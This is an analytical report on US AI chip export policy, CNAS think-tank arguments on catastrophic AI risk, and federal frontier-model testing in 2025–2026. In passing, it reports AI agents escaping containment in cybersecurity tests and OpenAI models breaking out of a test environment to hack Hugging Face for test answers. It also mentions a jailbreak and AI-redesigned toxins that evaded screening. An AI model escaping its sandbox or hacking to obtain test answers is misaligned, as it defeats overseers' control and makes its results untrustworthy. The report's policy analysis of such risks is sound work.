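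Nvidia made the change under heavy pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in November after news of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Ten days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied giving the former executive confidential information. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

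### From the Diffusion Framework to the H200

While Congress debated how to track chips, the administration was changing which ones Nvidia could sell.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with Biden's rules |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Framework; Trump announces AI deals in the Gulf |
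| July 2025 | The administration tells Nvidia that it will license H20 sales |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China |
| December 2025 | Trump says that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
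| November 2026 | BIS formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework and restricts remote access |

The Gulf deals, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, included plans for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Diffusion Framework would have capped the Emirates' chip imports. In comments CNAS published in July 2025, Janet Egan wrote that the framework had caused a "backlash from allies and partners". She saw its withdrawal and the Gulf deals as early signs that the administration would do more to promote American AI abroad than to restrict it. She did not call for the framework's return, but thought the new approach would need sustained diplomacy.

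The payments were a bigger break with earlier policy. Gordon's *U.S.-China chip war* (2025) notes that both Biden and Trump in his first term had justified controls as a way to limit China's technology. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make it safer. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) describes disbelief among security, economic and legal experts. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Trump called the later H200 payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

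Aarne, Fist and Withers had also wanted the government to offer companies better access to foreign markets, but in return for security features rather than the money Trump asked for. The January 2026 rule did attach security and supply conditions to H200 licences. But by the measure BIS uses in its rules, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20, the chip the administration had argued about in 2025.

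### Renting instead of selling

Four days after Trump confirmed the 15 percent deal, Egan and Lennart Heim proposed an alternative in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025). Chinese companies would get computing power over the internet, and the chips would stay with American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. They gave several reasons:

- *Control.* A chip that the United States sells is gone for good, while a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.
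- *Knowledge of users.* Cloud companies can check customers' identities and look for links to the Chinese military.
- *Leverage.* Every renewal of a contract is a chance to negotiate. Buyers replace their chips only every three to four years.
- *Revenue.* American companies earn money twice, when Nvidia sells the chips to a cloud company and when that company rents them out.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs 10,000 chips for a year, and partway through the year American officials learn that it works for the Chinese navy. They can block further sales if the laboratory bought the chips, but if it rents them through a cloud company, they can have the company end its access the same day. The laboratory would still keep any model it had already trained.

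Renting also has weaknesses. A front company can pass an identity check, and a cloud provider loses revenue each time it turns a customer away. Chinese companies can also see that Washington could cut them off. Egan and Heim valued that leverage, but it would give those companies a reason to buy Chinese chips when they could. Renting is therefore better for controlling how China uses American computing power than for keeping China dependent on it.

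Making Chinese developers dependent on American technology was central to the administration's case for selling chips to China. Supporters of exports wanted these developers "addicted to the American technology stack". AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* names the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as one advocate of exports. When he announced the H200 decision, Trump promised to protect national security, create jobs and "keep America's lead in AI", according to a critical article from the Daily Caller News Foundation. His officials argued that the sales would increase American companies' market share while the United States kept the better chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

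Some outside experts agreed. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting off American chips would push China to develop its own faster. Writing for CNAS in 2020, Rasser had made a similar argument about export controls in general.

Egan replied in September 2025 with CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*. Nvidia keeps its customers partly through CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips, but Huawei was working to make CUDA run on other chips. In the version that Just Security published, she noted that DeepSeek still trained its models on American hardware but was preparing to run them on Chinese chips. She expected Chinese companies to have setbacks but eventually to stop depending on U.S. technology.

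The evidence since then mostly supports her. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Beijing told data centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, even while considering allowing H200s for advanced research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not seem to be slowing China's effort to replace American technology.

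Of 103 Chinese models from a single year, 100 were trained on American hardware, according to an article in AI Frontiers. Supporters of chip sales can cite this figure because it shows that Chinese developers depended on American chips at the time. It also shows how much those chips had helped China's AI industry, and the article uses it to argue against exports.

The dispute is partly about how many chips China gets. The administration stressed that China would get older chips than American companies. The Carnegie Endowment replied in December 2025 that the number of chips matters far more than the chip model, because developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of them to train the largest systems. If so, the effect of the H200 decision depends on how many China buys. Imports were slow at first because Beijing "simultaneously approved and throttled" them, according to Lawfare. In May 2026,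 when Huang accompanied Trump to Beijing, an opinion writer in The Washington Times still described the trade as blocked by restrictions on both sides.

The administration did not adopt the renting proposal, which would have replaced a deal the president had negotiated himself. Location verification required less of the administration, which could allow wide chip sales and still check that the chips stayed in approved locations. This difference may explain why verification was better received, though no official has said so.

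Nvidia was a CNAS donor when Egan's articles opposed sales that the company wanted, which is some evidence of independence from donors. However, Amazon and Microsoft were also donors, and both would have gained customers from her plan with Heim. Nvidia would have lost less than it seems, since the cloud companies would have had to buy the chips from Nvidia.

### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies were already renting American chips, often from data centres in Southeast Asia. Export controls on physical chips did not cover this, as Fist and his co-authors had warned in June 2023. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict such rentals. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue 2026) names Megaspeed among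 the companies suspected of selling such access.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
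- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
- Data centres that already serve such Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. In 2023, Fist and Grunewald thought a laboratory needed far more chips than that for a leading model. Unlike Biden's 2023 order, the rule also counts linked data centres together.

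Many members of Congress also wanted the restriction that CNAS proposed, and the House had passed a bill on remote access more than once, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual disclosure. Nothing connects CNAS with the drafting.

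The rule makes renting harder but does not entirely rule out what Egan and Heim proposed. It targets data centres in third countries and applies when someone exports or transfers the chips, so a cloud company that keeps them in the United States may not need a licence. The government could also license foreign data centres that watch their Chinese customers closely. For now, the policy is roughly the reverse of what Egan and Heim advised, because a Chinese company can apply to buy H200s but faces new limits on renting chips.

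Congress may change the sales policy as well. Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act after the H200 decision. It would require the government to notify Congress before companies sold adversaries any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). In July 2026 the act was due to join the Chip Security Act in the Senate's defence bill. After Huang resigned, Emily Kilcrease and Chilukuri published a CNAS commentary that called the scandal a "wake-up call for Congress". In early December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Trump might have to bargain with lawmakers. Nvidia now accepted that Congress should work with the administration to decide which chips could go to countries of concern and how many.

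## How arguments about catastrophic risk changed after 2024

CNAS authors could argue for chip controls in similar terms under Biden and Trump, since both presidents wanted to stay ahead of China. They had to adjust their arguments about catastrophic risk more, because Trump's officials distrusted talk of AI safety. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much restriction "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. That year, CNAS authors increasingly presented safety measures as a way to protect American leadership. They named much the same dangers as before, but some of their requests to the government became weaker.

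### Five texts from 2024 and 2025

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) while Biden was president. They thought people were confusing catastrophic risks with existential ones, and distinguished the two by how well governments could cope. Local authorities can respond to an emergency, and regional authorities to a disaster. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of the state, which cannot control it at first, and causes large losses of life or great economic damage. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Drexel and Withers wanted security officials to concentrate on catastrophes because these were less speculative and would require less advanced AI. They conceded that existing systems had not yet clearly changed the risk in any one field.

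The next text, CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), came out on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. It was the AI chapter in a collection of advice to the new president. Fontaine introduced the collection in *The First 100 Days* (2025), arguing that changes of president are "defined as much by continuity as by change". A month later, Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri gave similar advice under their own names in *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy* (2025).

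In March 2025, Chilukuri and colleagues opened their submission on the AI Action Plan with the importance of "America's AI dominance", echoing the executive order they were answering. Drexel, one of the co-authors, then wrote CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which compares the AI competition to the nuclear and space races of the Cold War. The most detailed advice on safety came in November 2025, in the nine recommendations of *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers. Its title seems to answer Vance, whom they quote at the start.

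| Text | Dangers named | Main reason for acting | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Drexel and Withers | Biological weapons, financial crashes, accidental military clashes, loss of control | Protect the country's health, security and economy | Better tests of models; study of AI in high-risk fields; plans for catastrophes that start abroad |
| January 2025, AI chapter | Theft or hostile use of powerful models; chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats; failures that put people off AI | Stay ahead of China | Reports and tests for the largest models; legal authority to keep dangerous ones from adversaries |
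| March 2025, Chilukuri and colleagues | Theft of models, unreliable models, bioweapons | Secure "AI dominance" without harming national security | 17 items, including continued assessment of open-weight models |
| April 2025, Drexel | Failures in biological, cyber and nuclear systems; AI agents out of control; China's weak safety culture | A large lead lets the United States shape how the world uses AI | Widen the lead; talk less about risks; continue quiet diplomacy on safety |
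| November 2025, Egan and colleagues | Autonomous cyberattacks, bioweapons, malfunctions, loss of control | Prevent disasters that would hurt the country and set back American AI | Fund CAISI; prepare possible mandates; investigate incidents |

*Promethean Rivalry* differs from the other four. Drexel called the American focus on catastrophic risk "counterproductive" because some developing countries suspected that safety rules were meant to hold them back, and China encouraged the suspicion. He also thought China's poor safety culture was probably the greatest source of risk. If so, spreading American AI abroad might prevent more accidents than a limited agreement with Beijing.

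This was only a partial reversal. In 2024, Drexel and Withers had already judged that an AI catastrophe was especially likely to start in China and warned officials not to fixate on worst cases. *Promethean Rivalry* rates the chance of cooperation with China on catastrophic risk as "medium-low", but this is the highest rating among the four fields it covers. The biggest change was in how much Drexel wanted Washington to talk publicly about the danger.

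### The argument from nuclear power

Egan and Cole Salvador made the case for safety as a protection for the industry in CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a week before the March submission. Egan developed it with Michaels and Withers in November. It runs as follows:

1. AI causes a large and visible disaster, for example in cybersecurity, biotechnology or critical infrastructure.
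2. The public loses trust in AI.
3. People avoid the technology and politicians restrict it, so progress stalls, as nuclear power did after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.
4. China overtakes the United States in economic and military uses of AI, a danger that the version in Just Security spells out.
5. A government that prevents or contains such disasters therefore protects American leadership.

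Drexel and Withers had already raised this idea in June 2024, before Trump returned to office, when they mentioned incidents that "could hamstring development due to public backlash". They gave it only part of one sentence, but in 2025 it became one of the main reasons to act.

The second step is plausible, but Americans already distrust AI. In a 2024 Pew survey that Egan and colleagues cite, twice as many expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. Many people evidently use tools they distrust, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Smaller incidents have not stopped the industry. According to CNAS, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. A backlash is still possible, but it would probably take something on the scale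 of a disaster with many deaths.

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks. Egan and colleagues write that the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after the two accidents, and that support for new plants fell from a majority to a minority. But Chernobyl cannot have started the halt, because American approvals had stopped years earlier. Reactor orders had also been falling since the mid-1970s, as building costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The accidents probably worsened a decline that had already begun. Drexel wrote the same year that nuclear energy's economic benefits "proved marginal for both countries", the United States and the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had much less reason to worry about public opinion, so a public backlash cannot be the whole explanation.

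AI would also be harder to stop than nuclear power. A power company needs a regulator's permission to build a reactor, and local opponents can delay it for years. An AI company can usually release a model without permission, and its software ends up in products people already use at work. Data centres are more like reactors, since they need permits, electricity and some local goodwill.

Three Mile Island is another problem for the argument. Egan and colleagues point out that the reactor's containment worked and nobody died. The public still turned against nuclear power. This suggests that good safety engineering may not save an industry from a backlash, which is nearly the opposite of the fifth step.

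Their second example, aviation, supports that step better. Early airline leaders asked for federal regulation to reassure passengers. In 1921 Herbert Hoover called aviation the only industry that "favors having itself regulated by government". Several agencies and the military oversaw flying badly until 1958, when the new Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took over. Accidents then became rarer and air travel grew enormously. When Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, the FAA kept its power over safety. Public confidence fell after a midair collision in Washington in January 2025, but people kept flying.

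Egan and colleagues concede that aircraft fail in clearer ways than a general-purpose technology like AI. The FAA also has to certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, so the comparison with aviation supports compulsory approval of AI models better than it supports the voluntary arrangements that Egan and colleagues wanted to try first.

The fourth step assumes that an accident would slow the United States more than China. If Chernobyl helped turn Americans against reactors, a Chinese AI disaster could turn them against AI, and rules for American companies would not prevent that. Egan and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending talks with China on how to respond to incidents.

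### Dangers that would not slow the industry

If an AI model helped an amateur make a virus that killed 50,000 people, and nobody learned how he did it, the public would have no reason to turn against AI. American leadership would be safe, and the argument from nuclear power would give the government no reason to have acted. Egan and colleagues themselves warn that investigators may not be able to tell whether AI played a part in a cyberattack or a biological incident.

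Gradual harms pose a similar problem for the argument. In 2024, Drexel and Withers listed the loss of human skills and the damage AI could do to public information. Neither is likely to cause a sudden, widespread loss of trust. In an existential catastrophe, the setback to American companies would not be the main concern. The argument also gives companies a reason to hide accidents that are frightening but harmless.

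In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan and colleagues also give reasons to act that hold whether or not an accident would slow the industry. They argue that companies have too little incentive to pay for national security, and that only the government has the classified knowledge to judge some of the dangers. They cite a test of practical virology on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of experts in 2025. Most virologists in a survey had not expected a model to beat a top team until after 2030. The paper also describes how Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins such as ricin so that DNA companies' screening software missed them.

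### Changes of policy

Some of the change was in substance as well as wording. In 2023 Scharre had favoured export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. CNAS took a similar position in the January 2025 chapter, calling for "explicit authority" to keep dangerous new models from adversaries if technical safeguards proved insufficient, and treating this as a priority for Trump's first 100 days. Two months later Scharre and his seven co-authors asked the government only to keep assessing open-weight models and to be able to protect highly sensitive capabilities "if they do materialize". This was a retreat, because an assessment leaves companies free to publish their models.

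Politics is one possible explanation. Another is DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, because controls on American open models would have achieved less once China had a strong open model of its own. The March submission also had several authors, so Scharre may have deferred to the others without changing his own mind.

The retreat on reporting is easier to trace. Biden's 2023 order had required reports on the largest models. In November 2025 Egan and colleagues proposed only that OSTP and CAISI write a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing, in case voluntary sharing failed. They noted the objection that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act into peacetime regulation, but thought a narrower use might be easier to justify if the dangers became real. The law's main powers had lapsed on 30 September, so the plan would also have to consider other legal routes.

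They described several signs of failure but did not define it. Google had published a fuller safety evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a month after releasing the model. Lawyers had reportedly advised another developer against helping the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose the company to lawsuits or regulation. These examples suggest that the voluntary system was already failing in places.

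The backup plan's testing rules would go further than Biden's order, which covered only tests that companies had chosen to run. Egan and colleagues described a mandatory system in which a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before releasing a model with dangerous military or criminal uses. This requirement would be close to a licence, which Withers had recommended with Fist and Depp in July 2023. His later position was that the government should only prepare for such a rule, not that the rule would be wrong.

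The other recommendations in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* ask for a larger government role:

- *CAISI.* It would lead the government's work on AI risk with $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10–20 million it received in 2025. The money would pay for 100 staff at about $342,000 each including overheads ($34.2 million), contracts, grants, events and travel ($20 million) and computing power ($5 million).
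- *Whistleblowers.* Congress would protect employees who report serious dangers even when their company has broken no law.
- *Coordination.* OSTP and the National Security Council would lead a working group on AI and national security. It would prepare plans for different emergencies and report to Congress, at first every three months.
- *Allies.* The United States would align its policies on AI risks with theirs.
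- *Incident response.* AI companies would help to update the government's emergency procedures and take part in regular exercises.
- *Investigations.* A new AI Security Review Board would have full-time members and the power to demand evidence from companies.
- *Foreign governments.* The United States would discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries. Officials, academics and companies from the United States and China would start with semi-official talks.

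The proposed review board suggests that CNAS authors did not simply tell the Trump administration what it wanted to hear. Egan and colleagues asked the administration for a stronger version of the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members it had recently dismissed, in early 2025. That board had blamed a Chinese hack of Microsoft's cloud service on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. It had only part-time members, could not compel anyone to cooperate, and completed just three major investigations.

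### From "safety" to "security"

Depp signed the March 2025 submission as a member of the AI Safety and Stability project, the name CNAS had given it in 2022. An edition of the project's page under that name, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, lists *Promethean Rivalry*, so the name was in use until at least 22 April 2025. By late 2026 CNAS had a researcher with the title "Associate Fellow, AI Security and Stability". The change from "Safety" to "Security" came between these dates, and no public explanation from CNAS has been found.

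Others had made the same change. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* treated this as a shift in the institute's work. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. CNAS may have followed their example, or may have wanted to avoid a name that Trump's officials would dislike.

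The project's scope did not narrow when its name changed. Its old page described catastrophic failures broadly, as "accidents and unauthorized use". The new page still covers loss of control, one of the dangers people most associate with the word "safety".

### Survival or surrender

The new language may have kept safety measures alive under an administration that would have rejected them in their old form. Egan and colleagues repeatedly quote Trump's call for "smart rules" and then propose rules that his officials had not asked for. Other organisations took a similar approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership*, a response to the 2025 request for information, combined American leadership with trust. New America, a centre-left think tank, argued in its submission that AI could not help people flourish without "the trust required for AI adoption". These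 organisations had different politics, so their shared audience probably explains part of the similarity.

Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a grant of $156,770 from a fund for global catastrophic risks, and warns that badly aligned AI could pose "existential threats to global safety". This grant probably funded the November report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which thanks Founders Pledge for its support. The charity used the language of existential risk for its donors, while Egan and colleagues wrote for officials mainly about national security and American leadership.

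The opposite reading is that CNAS authors accepted the race that makes AI dangerous. Horowitz and Scharre had warned in 2021 of a "race to the bottom", and in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) Drexel and Withers had listed "geopolitical competitive pressures" among the conditions that make AI less safe. A year later, CNAS authors were using the race as an argument for safety. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) would be a serious danger to the United States.

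*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a harsher version of this criticism, objecting that people use the idea of an arms race with China to justify "the jettisoning" of proven safety frameworks. It cites a 2023 article by Drexel and Hannah Kelley as an example. That seems unfair, since in the part of the article that CNAS (2023) republished, Drexel and Kelley called worries about an AI arms race "well worth the attention they are receiving, and more". The criticism fits *Promethean Rivalry* somewhat better, because in it Drexel wrote that the race was already under way and that there were "no better feasible alternatives".

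He argued in his defence that two nearly equal rivals are more dangerous than one clear leader, because either would risk falling behind if it were careful. A large lead could give the United States time for safety work, but only if American companies slowed down, and a policy of lasting dominance gives them little reason to do so.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht, a writer on AI policy, welcomes governments taking real security risks seriously, but worries that describing AI as a security problem could hand control of the most advanced AI to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside organisations to share the power. Egan and colleagues partly address this concern with their reports to Congress and their civilian testing centre.

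The first reading explains most of the changes in wording, and the second is more convincing for *Promethean Rivalry* and the retreat on model weights. Neither applies to CNAS as a whole, because its authors disagreed. In April 2025 Drexel saw little hope for substantive agreements with China, though he had signed the March submission, which called for regular talks. Egan and colleagues also wanted talks.

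Egan's language changed again in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Six days later, she and Ruby Scanlon published CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). They argued directly from misalignment, the tendency of AI systems to pursue goals their makers did not intend, and warned of "powerful systems we cannot control". They also noted that failures inside a company's own systems can stay hidden, which the argument about public trust cannot account for.

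Egan had recommended a backup plan in November, but she now wanted Congress to require companies to report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models. Trump was still president, so either the political obstacle to writing plainly about loss of control had been smaller than the 2025 texts might suggest, or the incident had reduced it.

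## Federal testing of frontier models in 2026

In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers asked the government to put CAISI in charge of AI risks and to prepare for compulsory tests in case voluntary ones failed. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It kept the tests voluntary, gave the lead to three other agencies and covered only cyber abilities. Anthropic's new Mythos model influenced the order much more than anything CNAS had published.

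### The order of 2 June

Much of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computer systems. The Treasury Department had 30 days to form a "clearinghouse" in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would look for software flaws and decide which to fix first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and help organisations such as rural hospitals get better defensive tools.

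Section 3 of the order, which the administration published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the models themselves. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary process, which would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model".
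2. Officials measure its cyber abilities with a classified test. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether the model is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

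The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. But a company can decline to take part at any stage. The section also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Biden's 2023 order used computing power to decide which models to cover. The 2026 order uses measured abilities instead, so it excludes large models that are poor at hacking and includes small ones that are unusually good at it. But officials need a working model to test, so they may learn about a model months later than they would have from a report on training plans.

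### What CNAS researchers objected to

The next day, CNAS published comments from five of its researchers on the order. Vivek Chilukuri thought the voluntary arrangement could work, but questioned how long it would. If companies could release the equivalent of cyber weapons without consulting anyone, he wrote, the country's security would depend on "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies". He also pointed out that the order did not settle what would happen if a developer and the government disagreed about whether a model was covered.

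Caleb Withers questioned how voluntary the process would be, and events later that month supported his doubts. He expected developers to remember the "carrots and sticks available to the government" because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models.

The administration's main argument for voluntary tests was that regulation would slow American companies down. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the AI task force that Trump later set up, added that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, and warned against assuming "a static set of knowledge" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). Egan and colleagues had also worried about how quickly AI changes, but concluded that the government should prepare stricter rules in advance.

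Daniel Remler called CAISI's absence from the agencies in charge "a mystery", given its experience. The order names CAISI's parent body, NIST, only as an agency to consult. Remler conceded that the NSA had the expertise, but feared that putting an intelligence agency in charge would worry allies who were considering American technology. Fist and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the NSA advise evaluators, but Remler's objection was to the NSA making the final decision.

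The order gives no reason for its choice of agencies. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the Treasury's role in the clearinghouse to concern for the financial sector and to the personal involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By October, according to Curi, the Commerce Department was managing the model reviews after all and had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CAISI is the department's obvious office for this work, but officials told it to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

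James Sanders pointed out that the process applied only to models a company planned to release. Companies also use new models internally, for example in research, and the order might encourage them to keep more models in-house. A review tied to release could easily miss a failure like the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed seven weeks later.

Sanders also noted that the order covered cyber risks but not biological ones. The 2025 Action Plan, however, had already directed CAISI to test models for biological dangers. He also found the secrecy of the new tests unusual, because evaluators often hide their questions but routinely publish their methods and results. He thought secrecy could give officials more freedom to adjust the threshold, but would require everyone else to trust their judgement.

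Other comments were about whether the order's cyber defences would work. Michelle Nie wrote that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since 2025 and that the president's latest budget would cut its funding by another $707 million. Chilukuri doubted that rural hospitals, many of them a decade behind on basic security, could repair flaws as fast as new models found them. He also worried about allies. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States, had received access to Mythos only that week.

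### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) also cancels Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". The March 2025 request by Chilukuri and colleagues that CAISI keep carrying out Biden's memorandum was therefore *not adopted*. The cancelled guidance probably includes the companion document on human control over nuclear decisions, although the administration had promised such control in May.

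Another provision, close to CNAS's advice, gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The partnerships may involve sharing intelligence, vetting staff and testing defences together. They also cover "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on the answers of a better one. Chilukuri and colleagues had asked for the NSA's help with security at AI laboratories, but Anthropic and others had also wanted government help, so this is a *shared proposal*.

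NSPM-11 also requires testing of the AI that national security agencies use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this requirement as a departure from earlier guidance. The tests protect the government's own operations and do not affect what companies may release. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again. The definition may be left over from a draft, or the term may appear in the classified annex.

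### Two models go offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any "foreign person" use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) is the fullest account by someone associated with CNAS. Martijn Rasser, who wrote much of CNAS's early work on export controls, reports that Amazon researchers had apparently found a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Bessent, and Lutnick's letter followed within about a day. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser says public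 access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, though others give 1 July.

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. The government relied on export law, but a foreigner who queries a model on an American server receives only an answer, and the software stays in the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the Commerce Department could have listed the models as controlled goods instead. The category that would have covered them came from Biden's Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration had abandoned in 2025. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the directive.

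In its January 2025 advice to Trump, CNAS called for "explicit authority" to keep dangerous models from adversaries. The June action had a similar aim but lacked that clear authority, and it cut off Americans and allies along with adversaries. Egan and colleagues had also recommended "policy playbooks" listing the government's legal powers in various emergencies and the officials to alert. Officials made little visible use of any such plan in June.

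Rasser proposed an agency, created by law, that would review the security of frontier models and have emergency powers suited to the purpose. Its review powers would resemble those of the regulator that Fist and colleagues had wanted in 2023. Rasser expected critics to say that industry would capture the agency or politicians would misuse it. He replied that officials had just shut down two models because of one company's unvalidated claim about another, and that this was already a form of capture. The new agency could still be captured or misused, but if it published its procedures, it would at least leave a record that courts and Congress could examine.

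The shutdown also changed what other companies understood "voluntary" to mean. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank is progressive and has political reasons to criticise Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

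The administration's system resembles licensing in that a company now has good reason to wait for approval. Unlike a normal licensing system, however, it has no published criteria and may have no way to appeal, so it is not what CNAS authors recommended in 2023.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) explains that other developers could not tell which models the framework covered or who counted as a trusted partner.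 The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Secrecy is justified for the questions in a cyber test, and perhaps for the threshold, because publishing them could show attackers what to aim for. This is a weaker reason to hide who receives early access or how a company can dispute a decision.

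On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Under the voluntary accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later.

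Officials told Curi that audits and direct reports to company boards could be as effective as government oversight because of securities law. They presumably meant that a company could be liable if it assured investors that its models were safe after an auditor had warned the board otherwise. That gives directors a reason to listen to auditors, but securities law protects investors and does much less for people outside the company, who would suffer most from a biological attack.

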